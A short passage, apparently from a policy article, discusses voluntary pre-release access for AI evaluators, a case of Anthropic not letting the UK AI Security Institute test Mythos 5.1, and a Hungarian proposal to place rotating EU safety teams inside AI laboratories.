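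Developers can also turn evaluators away while access remains voluntary. Martino Lena points out that Anthropic didn't let the UK's AI Security Institute test Mythos 5.1 before release. A few days later, Anthropic's chief executive committed the company to having outside evaluators work inside it. Hungary has proposed putting EU safety teams inside the laboratories. These teams could read the logs as tests ran, instead of a year later, and could object before a misleading report came out. But people who share an office with the developers for years may come to see the risks as the developers do. The EU would therefore have to rotate them, which would take far more than 40 people.
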